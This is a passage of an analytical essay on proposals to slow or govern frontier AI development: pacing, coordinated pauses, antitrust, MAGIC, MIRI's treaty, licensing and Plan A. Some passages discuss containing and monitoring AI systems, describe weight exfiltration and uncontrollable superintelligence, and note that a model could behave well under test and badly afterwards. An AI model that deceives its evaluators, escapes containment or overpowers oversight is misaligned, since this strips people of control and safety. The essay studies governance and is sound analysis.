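A release delay also does nothing about dangers that arise inside a company, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own tests. ChinaTalk says that such a delay isn't pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before. Nor would a delay stop a spy from stealing an unreleased model. Its benefit also overlaps with that of anti-distillation measures, so counting both in full would overstate their combined effect. If companies already prevent most copying, a delay adds less.

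Copying may be hardest to stop in software, where it matters most because AI research is mostly software work. When a developer uses Claude to write software, the model's reasoning can stay hidden, but its actions, such as editing files and running tests, remain visible. Chinese laboratories can train on those actions and check the resulting code by running it. In ChinaTalk's view, they have copied most in software and are closest to the Americans there. An average gap of seven months may therefore overstate how much time the United States has before a Chinese developer can automate its own research.

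### How large a lead would be enough

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, drew the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. He said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", in remarks quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. 80,000 Hours thinks the same gap should reassure people who want to slow down, because China has stayed this close only with American help. Neither Sacks nor 80,000 Hours says what size of lead would change their mind.

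Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at GovAI, doubts that there is a specific lead that people would consider large enough for slowing down. On a trip to Washington, she heard several people say that the United States should first get further ahead and would then feel comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead was enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian doesn't think China is close to overtaking the United States, but she objects that people set aside the measured gap and cite another Chinese advantage, such as talent, electricity or data, as a reason slowing down is still too risky.

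Qian thinks most of these advantages matter little for pacing. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and more power does not make up for a shortage of chips. The Chinese researchers who make the news by returning home are also exceptions. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. But Qian thinks correcting such errors will not help much if people make them because they are already afraid of losing. "Get ahead first" then becomes a permanent argument against regulation, and can even become an argument for letting AI improve itself faster, which is what Amodei wants to slow.

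This seems to me a serious difficulty for the politics of Amodei's plan, though less so for its logic.

Amodei asked for his waiting period without first demanding a longer lead, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days is shorter than every estimate of the lead given so far. Congress could also write a minimum lead into the law, so that the limits lapse if an independent measure shows the lead falling below, say, four months. People would then have to debate the number before they had reason to be frightened.

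Lengthening the lead may also make an agreement with China harder to reach. NDTV reports that Washington has to be careful because Beijing can answer new controls by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. China might well conclude that "pacing" means containment, and Beijing's first response to the September essay, dismissing it as fearmongering, seems to support that reading.

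Amodei can reply that his plan works for a while without Chinese cooperation, and that he still wants talks on safety. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, adds that China's position may change once its companies see catastrophic risks in their own models. But the lead will eventually run out, and if the controls that lengthened it have also soured relations with China, the Americans will need an agreement when it is hardest to get.

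### Pacts among the leading firms

A pact among the leading firms in one country could keep any of them from gaining when another slows down. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out how such a pact might run in 2023. Their scheme has five steps:

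1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, and puts safety measures in place.
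5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

A pause begins when a danger is discovered, so nobody has to guess in advance how long it should last. The developers also stop publishing related research and restrict access to similar models already in use, which leaves followers outside the pact less to copy. Alaga and Schuett do not settle how dangerous a result must be, or how similar two models must be, before other developers have to stop.

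They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who holds the developers to their word.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks the pause | Who decides on a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Nobody formally; the public and whistleblowers apply pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
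| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least, since a single developer who stays out might be enough to cause severe harm. Under a contract, a developer could still pay the fine and carry on. They find the mutual auditor particularly promising because every developer faces the same tests and the auditor can see inside each company. Amodei's embedded evaluators could grow into something similar. If developers used different auditors, however, a lagging developer might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

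### Competition law

A pact of this kind might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main competition law, prohibits agreements between firms that restrain trade, such as a cartel of rivals who jointly limit their output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a pacing agreement can look like a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Good intentions may not protect the firms. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, and only then at its purpose.

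Bergmayer thinks the companies chose their words badly and could have announced joint work on safety protocols, then let slower releases follow from it. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further, arguing that the law already protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe, under a doctrine that allows restraints needed for a legitimate joint project.

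If AI companies agree on a common level of safety, they could come to treat it as a maximum. Something similar happened in Europe, where carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars for that agreement.

American officials have been more open to talks about safety than to an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He suspects them of trying to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory that had a concern.

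OpenAI says it needs no antitrust waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. But Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says Amodei requested a waiver for a different kind of talks, on joint limits to the pace of development. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes the same distinction about a 2014 policy statement that officials often cite. The statement reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats, but it does not settle whether rivals may coordinate on pace, output or release dates.

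Congress could remove the problem by exempting pacing agreements. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption, which would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reported in September that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. As described, it covers warnings between companies but not promises to slow down. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

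A law that imposed the same waiting period on every frontier developer would avoid the difficulty, because the companies would not need an agreement with one another. It would also bind any developer that refused to join a pact. Anton Leicht, Singer's colleague at Carnegie, thought in mid-September that Congress was unlikely to act in time and noted that Trump had shown no interest in pacing. He also warned that if even one major developer keeps going, the world faces almost as much risk as before.

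## The view that advanced AI should be banned or reserved to one international body

If one developer who carries on can undo most of the good of a slowdown, an obvious remedy is to stop everyone. Two groups have worked out how states might do that. The first would make an exception for one international laboratory, which would develop advanced AI while its member states ban the same work everywhere else. The second would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops anyone from advancing towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely.

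### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that only one international body be allowed to build advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The United States had already suggested a single international owner for another dangerous technology, atomic energy, in the Baruch Plan of 1946.

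MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop AI above a set level. Hausenloy and colleagues want the rule to apply before training, because a system might improve so quickly during training that tests on the finished model would come too late.

The MAGIC proposal includes two compute thresholds. If a training run reaches the lower "Frontier Threshold", the country where it takes place would oversee it, with strict reporting and regular audits. Runs that reach the higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default outside MAGIC. Under the proposal, governments should make cloud companies block training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). The proposal gives no figure for the lower threshold. Developers of narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

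Cloud companies are a convenient place to start because most AI developers rent computers from them, and these companies already track how much each customer uses. In the longer run, members would also have to control the chips by keeping a directory of them and restricting exports of AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

Inside MAGIC, researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, which was among the best in 2023. They would look for designs that people can understand and whose abilities have known limits. They would first try to build a model that matches existing ones and that they can prove safe. Then they would slowly build more capable ones, and whenever a proof failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines.

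So MAGIC could advance as its proofs allowed. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that the compute threshold for everyone else would have to be lowered over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

Under Hausenloy and colleagues' plan, the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development would first adopt national moratoria, then turn them into a treaty establishing MAGIC. They describe their aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". They leave aside whether states would agree to this.

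### A halt led by the United States and China

MIRI's technical governance team has drafted a treaty, which it would prefer to a halt by one country alone. The team published the draft in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), and later revised it. Each party would promise not to develop superintelligence or permit work that materially advances towards it.

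The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a system for this ability, so parties would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The limits are listed below, with the time it would take to reach them on 16 and on 10,000 H100 chips.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
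|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week | Up to 17 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run | A week to two years | 17 minutes to 28 hours |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years | More than 28 hours |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned | More than 10 weeks | More than 3 hours |

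The ban starts well below the amount of computation developers already use for training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had used about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much training would produce a dangerous system. People could still use existing models, but further training would be limited. This restriction is aimed particularly at open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips could otherwise keep improving.

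Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would also have to be housed in a declared facility, where monitors could watch how the chips were used. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The chips would still belong to their owners, who could run permitted work on them remotely.

The most contentious part is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, 16 unmonitored chips could do in 27 days what takes them two years now. Eventually home computers would be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues don't want governments to monitor those. A single invention can also match years of gradual progress. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models,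 cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, let developers train across scattered sites to avoid monitoring, or produce better AI chips. It would ban some of this research and require supervision of the rest. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

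MAGIC relies on lowering the threshold instead. At the same rate of progress, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP set in October 2023 would have had to fall to about 4 × 10²² by October 2026. A limit that low would cover a good deal of ordinary work, which helps explain the research ban but does not necessarily make it more acceptable.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. Either country could veto decisions of the technical body that would run the system day to day. That body's director could change the thresholds in an emergency, but only for thirty days unless the council approved. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore them.

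Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that did not join, and would need authorisation even to sell them other advanced chips. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries under monitoring, although Scher and colleagues would consider banning that too. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but during those months it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

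The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts agreed on methods that work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build advanced AI, so the halt might end in something quite like MAGIC. Meeting these conditions could take decades.

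### A route in stages

Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign such a treaty. They sketch a possible route to it, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start to track chips and pay for research on verification.
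2. They open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year, and warn each other of very large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and try out the checks on each other, while more countries make commitments of their own.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. The world works on alignment, and on problems such as misuse and the concentration of power.
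6. Once it has solved them, it builds superintelligence with safeguards.

In the fourth stage, monitors would take charge of clusters with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by day 10, and those with more than 100 by day 100. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to round up everything it covers, but according to an appendix, the smallest clusters are expected to take until the second year.

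Small steps are easier to agree on than a ban, and arms control has often begun with them. But the authors say that every delay makes the treaty harder to enforce, because chips spread and algorithms improve. Their design controls training and mostly leaves people free to run existing models. That made sense in August 2025, when they judged that no existing AI could do much to bring superintelligence closer. If models can do AI research themselves, monitors must also watch how people use them, which is far more intrusive. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* thought models could soon be able to do this research, so the first three stages may take more time than is left.

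### Why supporters want a ban

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt is justified even without certainty that AI will kill everyone. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and that people take stringent precautions against far smaller risks, for example in the nuclear industry. They reject racing on and pausing later because nobody would know when to stop, and a mistake could be irreversible. A halt would also give governments time to deal with mass unemployment and with AI that upsets the military balance, so people who doubt the extinction argument might still support it.

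Andrea Miotti, one of the three people who designed MAGIC, now campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI through the non-profit ControlAI. In September 2026, he responded in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* to the calls for pacing from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. He wrote that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand".

He describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that no human can control and that could overpower governments. By that description, no country would win by building it first, because it would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. He proposes an American ban, along with a policy by the United States and its allies to prevent and deter development anywhere, beginning with bilateral agreements. Later that month, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While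 We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

Miotti's "nothing" is too strong if researchers can use the extra time for safety work, as Amodei expects. But Miotti would be right if the safety problem is too hard to solve in that time, because the same unsafe system would then arrive a little later. They disagree largely about how long the safety work will take.

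The campaign has attracted politicians of very different views. Miotti notes that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for prohibition. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Lord Hunt explained early in 2026 that the letter's signatories wanted work to stop until scientists agree that it can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. Hunt also reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed.

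In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence at home and commit the government to seek an international ban. By October, more than 70 MPs and peers had urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban and an international agreement, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026). In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill with similar aims. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari later called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said it could not wait until 2027.

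People who hold this view may not all want the same thing. Miotti says that a ban would not affect the AI that countries need for defence and competitiveness. Under MIRI's limits, however, no company could train a new general-purpose model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 without a special exemption. A law that banned only superintelligence itself would be much easier to pass, but companies could then get as close to it as they liked. The draft treaty is meant to prevent that, because nobody knows where superintelligence begins.

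### A joint project that bans nobody

International cooperation can also add a new developer of advanced AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan of this kind for what it calls AI bridge powers, countries with real strength in AI but too little to reach the frontier alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, published the plan in November 2025.

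They think that if such countries rely on American or Chinese systems, the supplier can cut them off or set unfavourable terms, but that without those systems their economies and armed forces may fall behind. The countries could instead pool their chips, data and researchers to build frontier models together, as several European countries did with Airbus aircraft. Of the 100 most cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

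Funding is harder to find. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, and they mention that Amodei expected runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion as early as 2026. They hope to save money by using new methods and focusing on reliability, which they consider a neglected market.

The plan contains no ban, and the partnership would have no power over anyone else's work. If American companies paused, the partnership would be one more developer behind them with a reason to continue, since its purpose is to reach the frontier and keep up with it. Yet Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who has warned of catastrophe, helped write the plan, as did a member of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. They and their co-authors expect a responsible public project to attract researchers and push others to behave better,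 much like Amodei's "race to the top". They also think frontier models of their own would give these countries a say in any global agreement. That might make a later treaty fairer, but the treaty would also have to stop one more developer.

### A capable state that stays outside

If a rich country with good researchers and 100,000 H100s declined to join, its chips could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under three hours and do a hundred times as much training in 12 days, on the assumptions in MIRI's draft. Export controls would not remove those chips, so they would constrain the country only gradually, as the chips wore out or became obsolete over the next few years.

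MAGIC's members would deny this country new chips and offer it a share of the benefits if it joined. Hausenloy and colleagues describe no stronger measure. The country could overtake MAGIC, which would be moving slowly or would have stopped to wait for a proof. MAGIC's secrecy would at least slow the country down by leaving it little to copy.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China halted, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. The coalition could use that time to offer the outsider security guarantees and access to AI hardware. If the outsider refused and there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres.

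Members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack of this kind as an act of aggression, but the outsider would have made no such promise. The threat of attack might stop an outsider with few means to hit back. If the outsider or its protector had nuclear weapons, however, an attack could start the sort of war that the treaty is partly meant to prevent. The paper notes that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

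The countries that stay out could include France or India, which might object that the United States and China could rewrite the rules between themselves. The Oxford blueprint is supposed to end this kind of dependence. Giving such countries seats on the Executive Council would make it easier for them to join. But the council acts only by consensus, so every new seat adds a veto, and Scher and colleagues want few members so that it can act quickly.

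### The danger of being the only builder

Even if every state joined, MAGIC would still be building the technology that its members considered too dangerous for anyone else to build. Its great advantage over today's companies would be having no competitors. It could therefore accept safer designs, which are likely to be slower and less profitable, and wait for years if it had to.

But MAGIC's researchers could have no competitors and still not know how to make the system safe. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that the safer designs they have in mind are only a theoretical possibility, with little evidence to support them. Scher and colleagues reject the joint project because nobody, including any international body, knows how to align very advanced AI. If the researchers never produced the proofs, MAGIC would in practice be a permanent ban. It could also cause the catastrophe it was founded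 to prevent if its members grew impatient and accepted weaker proofs.

MAGIC's safety research could also be dangerous. If MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, which would be easier to understand, anyone who obtained the method could use it to make the largest models far more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting results before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. They also concede that a single secretive site might make slower progress than several independent groups. They would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though it would be harder to guard. Such a network would be closer to Plan A, a proposal to license several builders.

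The secrecy makes it harder to say who would control the result. Hausenloy and colleagues want nearly every country to join the ban but only a few vetted people to do the most advanced research. Most members would have to trust those people and the government of the host country. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore, but they propose no voting rules and do not say who would decide that a proof was good enough. If MAGIC succeeded, a member would be most tempted to seize it when its systems were most powerful, and the other members would have given up the means to build systems to counter it.

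Power would be even more concentrated if one of today's companies built a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think that perhaps one to ten people would control it, if it obeyed its makers. An international body could spread that power more widely, but only if its members could in practice overrule the people running the machines. A halt would postpone the question of who should have control. Scher and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the world would have time to create institutions capable of governing such a project before anyone started it.

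## The view that several developers should build under international licences

Licensing several companies to keep developing advanced AI is an alternative to both an open race and a single builder. Each company would need permission to start a large training run, and the rules would be the same in every participating country. The authorities could stop one developer without stopping all of them, and no state would have to hand the technology to a laboratory it might not control.

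### One application, from plan to withdrawal

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, invented a company called Unicorn AI to show how a national law of this kind might work. Unicorn, a spin-out from Google DeepMind, has just raised a lot of money and plans a training run with about four times the compute at which the law begins to apply. The account below treats Unicorn as an applicant under an international regime. No such regime exists, so the account combines steps from several proposals. It assumes a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so Unicorn's run would take 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

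Unicorn first has to declare the run. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes a simple version of this rule, in which the United States and China agree to forbid any run above the threshold unless the developer declares it in advance and lets monitors watch. Each country then has warning of the other's runs, but development can continue.

A licence also requires the regulator to decide whether a developer may train a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that developers submit a risk assessment and wait for approval before they train. Because the model would not exist yet, the regulator would have to judge it from Unicorn's earlier models, safety plans and security. It could refuse or attach conditions, such as a limit on total compute or a requirement to stop for tests halfway through training.

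During training, the data centre reports how its chips are used, which is another of Belfield's proposals. On 100,000 H100s at full speed, Unicorn's run should take nearly seven weeks. If the reports show the chips working on it for ten weeks, either they ran well below full speed or Unicorn used about 50% more compute than it declared. Inspectors could then ask which of these happened.

The regulator can test a model once it exists. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that developers check for specific dangerous capabilities before release. Models that do not meaningfully add to large-scale risks would fall outside the international rules. Dangerous models could often be sold with technical safeguards, though a few would need tighter restrictions.

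*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, recounts how the Trump administration restricted Anthropic and OpenAI models in June 2026. Those restrictions came close to this kind of control. A licensing law could replace such improvised measures with criteria that developers know in advance.

To prevent accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, the licence would also have to cover what a company does with a model internally.

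The regulator can also withdraw permission. During training this is fairly simple, because the data centre can cut Unicorn off. After training, the regulator can order the company to stop serving the model and secure its weights. But a licence to publish the weights is in effect permanent, because published weights can't be recalled, so a regulator should want much stronger evidence before granting one.

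### Licensing companies or certifying states

Unicorn could apply to an international body or to a regulator in its own country. If the international body licensed companies directly, the same officials would judge every applicant by the same standard. But foreign officials would decide what an American or Chinese company may build, and they would need to see the company's most valuable secrets. O'Keefe thinks governments guard their control over their AI industries too closely to accept this at present.

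The alternative is for Unicorn to apply to its own country's regulator, while the international body checks that the regulator is doing its job properly. The body certifies states, and a state that fails the check loses its certificate, which affects every company in it. Careful companies therefore have a reason to want strict enforcement against careless ones. But if the body could punish a single negligent American laboratory only by decertifying the United States, it would probably hesitate for a long time.

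Both arrangements depend on national oversight. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a study of restraint between two states, concludes that a government that cannot see what its own AI industry is doing cannot prove to a rival that it is complying. RAND therefore recommends that states treat licensing, compute registers and data centre audits as part of their security policy. A country could start on these measures before any treaty exists.

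### Certification backed by trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for certifying states. It proposes that states establish an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions, rather than companies or projects, whose oversight meets international standards. Under this proposal, certified states would enforce the standards by banning imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions the inputs for AI, such as specialised chips.

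Suppose a country exports cars, has one AI laboratory some way behind the frontier, and does not regulate it. Ordinary export controls would keep chips from the laboratory. Under certification, a carmaker that used the laboratory's AI to design its vehicles would also lose its foreign customers. The carmaker probably employs more people than the laboratory and has more influence, so the government would face pressure at home to seek certification.

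The penalty would grow as companies put AI to more uses, but it would also become harder to apply. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a car whether an uncertified model wrote some of its software, so exporters would have to document their supply chains. The penalty would also hurt the importing countries, which would lose the goods. They could manage without a small economy's exports, but losing China's would be so expensive that they might prefer to certify China on generous terms.

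The approach leaves a gap because it covers only civilian AI. The import ban, the more original part of the scheme, would not affect a military project that sells nothing abroad, though refusing the project chips might still slow it down.

Countries without frontier laboratories could also use access to their markets to put pressure on those that have them. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an October article by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union pool their markets and admit only AI companies that test their models before release and submit to independent audits. This might work well on American companies that want those customers, but it would do little to restrain a trailing developer that is content to sell only in its own country.

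### Benefits in exchange for compliance

O'Keefe's scheme, Chips for Peace, puts more weight on what members receive. Its name recalls "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower set out how the United States would promote peaceful nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and stopping non-members from undercutting the arrangement.

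The benefits could include cheap access to advanced models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training, or cash. O'Keefe thinks the countries that would receive these benefits should say what would make the bargain attractive, because many poorer countries feel that similar promises about nuclear technology were never fully kept.

The offer is backed by the threat of exclusion from the chip supply chain. A state that broke the rules could lose access to frontier hardware and software. In 2024, the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90% of the supply chain's value. TSMC in Taiwan made 90% of advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands was the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. To decide which states deserve exclusion, the organisation's experts would inspect members, members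 would assess one another, and powerful states would use their own intelligence services.

O'Keefe acknowledges that if the benefits are generous, a country might join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with them. When a country leaves, the other members can immediately stop sending it money and cut off its access to models that run elsewhere, but they cannot easily recover chips or weights. So the safest benefits are those that leave the recipient dependent on the giver. That may disappoint the countries in the Oxford blueprint, which wanted to build their own frontier models to escape such dependence.

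O'Keefe expects the scheme to work best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that builds frontier systems for its own armed forces would have to police itself. It might also go easy on a favoured company.

He leaves open whether China could join. China is trying to make its own advanced chips. If it succeeds, the threat of exclusion will be much weaker against China, the follower that worries Americans most.

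### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, starts from an agreement with China. It is a policy proposal written as a year-by-year story that runs until 2040, with supplements on how each part would work. The AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction" and considers it "plausible enough to aim for". According to Buteau, in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, the group's default expectation is still the race it described in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. In the new story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did not act.

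Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but is not listed among its authors, explains its rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). American leaders make only good decisions, while everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart the Americans when that serves their own interests. The scenario can therefore help a reader judge whether China might accept such an offer, but it assumes that an American president would make one.

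In the story, a series of alarming AI advances convinces the American government that it cannot control events while the race continues. It proposes joint regulation, and China agrees because it also fears losing control and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie.

The two governments do not trust each other, so the deal rests on chips:

1. They take joint control of new chips. The few companies and factories able to make them may sell only to licensed customers, and both countries send auditors.
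2. They trace existing chips, using the makers' sales records and the enormous electricity demand of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
3. They move these chips, and all new ones, into licensed data centres called whitesites, where each side can inspect the other's work.

The licence thus applies to both the chip buyer and the building that houses the chips. Alexander reports that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare.

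American and Chinese companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, keep training and selling models below a capability ceiling, which the two governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. Other countries join later, roughly as observers, with little real vote. In return for following the rules, they get access to the models, data centres on their own territory and a share of the wealth that AI creates.

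That wealth is a large part of what the plan offers. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising their interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, say the economy would still roughly double every year during the slowdown. Governments would auction permits for new computing capacity and robots, and pay the proceeds to citizens. In the story, these payments begin in 2033 at $25,000 per person per year. Buteau doubts that the change could go so smoothly, since factories, housing and power grids take much longer to build than software. If growth were much slower than promised, members would have less reason to stay.

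### Open research and the pause of 2035

Unusually, Plan A requires developers to publish their research, including improvements to algorithms. This is meant to discourage racing, because a company has less reason to take a dangerous shortcut if its rivals can read about it and use it too. Buteau points out that somebody would have to decide where AI research ends and ordinary software, mathematics or chip design begins. If officials defined AI research narrowly, companies could keep their work secret by moving it into those other fields.

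Publication might also spread a method for building dangerous AI cheaply. A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers would probably find a learning algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, which would make controls on giant data centres useless. He wanted to restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearance. One of the scenario's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if there were enough political will.

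Another participant asked what secrecy would achieve if both governments knew the algorithm, since each could then run it without the other knowing. The question is fair, but secrecy would at least keep the method from everyone else. MIRI's draft would ban much of this research, while Plan A would try to slow it down and would publish what remains. The two plans differ most over the danger from this research, which their supporters find the hardest to measure.

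In 2035 the developers stop raising the limit on AI capability, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. They spend the next five years using those systems to study alignment, and superintelligence follows in 2040. Alexander explains that the plan does not rely on these systems being trustworthy. Developers keep them in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them, and people examine anything suspicious.

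The AI Futures Project doesn't expect such an agreement to last indefinitely, which is one reason for ending the pause. As a safeguard in case the deal collapses early, it proposes siting or building the largest data centres so that the other side could disable or destroy them before a side that cheated gained a decisive advantage. Buteau calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine.

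The project also sketches other plans. Plan B relies on sabotage, Plan C is a shorter slowdown, Plan D is the race, and Plan S is a shutdown. One author said in the discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The case for Plan A over a shutdown depends on the belief that highly capable AI can help make its successors safe, and that developers can contain it while it does.

### A pause that safety institutes can order

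The designs so far require permission in advance. The conditional AI safety treaty, described in the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, would instead let work continue until AI safety institutes judged the danger too great, for example because people might lose control of a system. States would then stop the work. AI safety institutes are the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. The Observatory, a non-profit organisation, first proposed the treaty in *Time* magazine and developed it in a 2025 paper.

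A government that doubts the danger could sign such a treaty more easily than a ban, because it would give up nothing unless the institutes found a problem. But the institutes would have to find it in time, and a model that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards would not trigger a pause. Governments also fund the institutes, and might pressure them when a finding would cost a national company billions.

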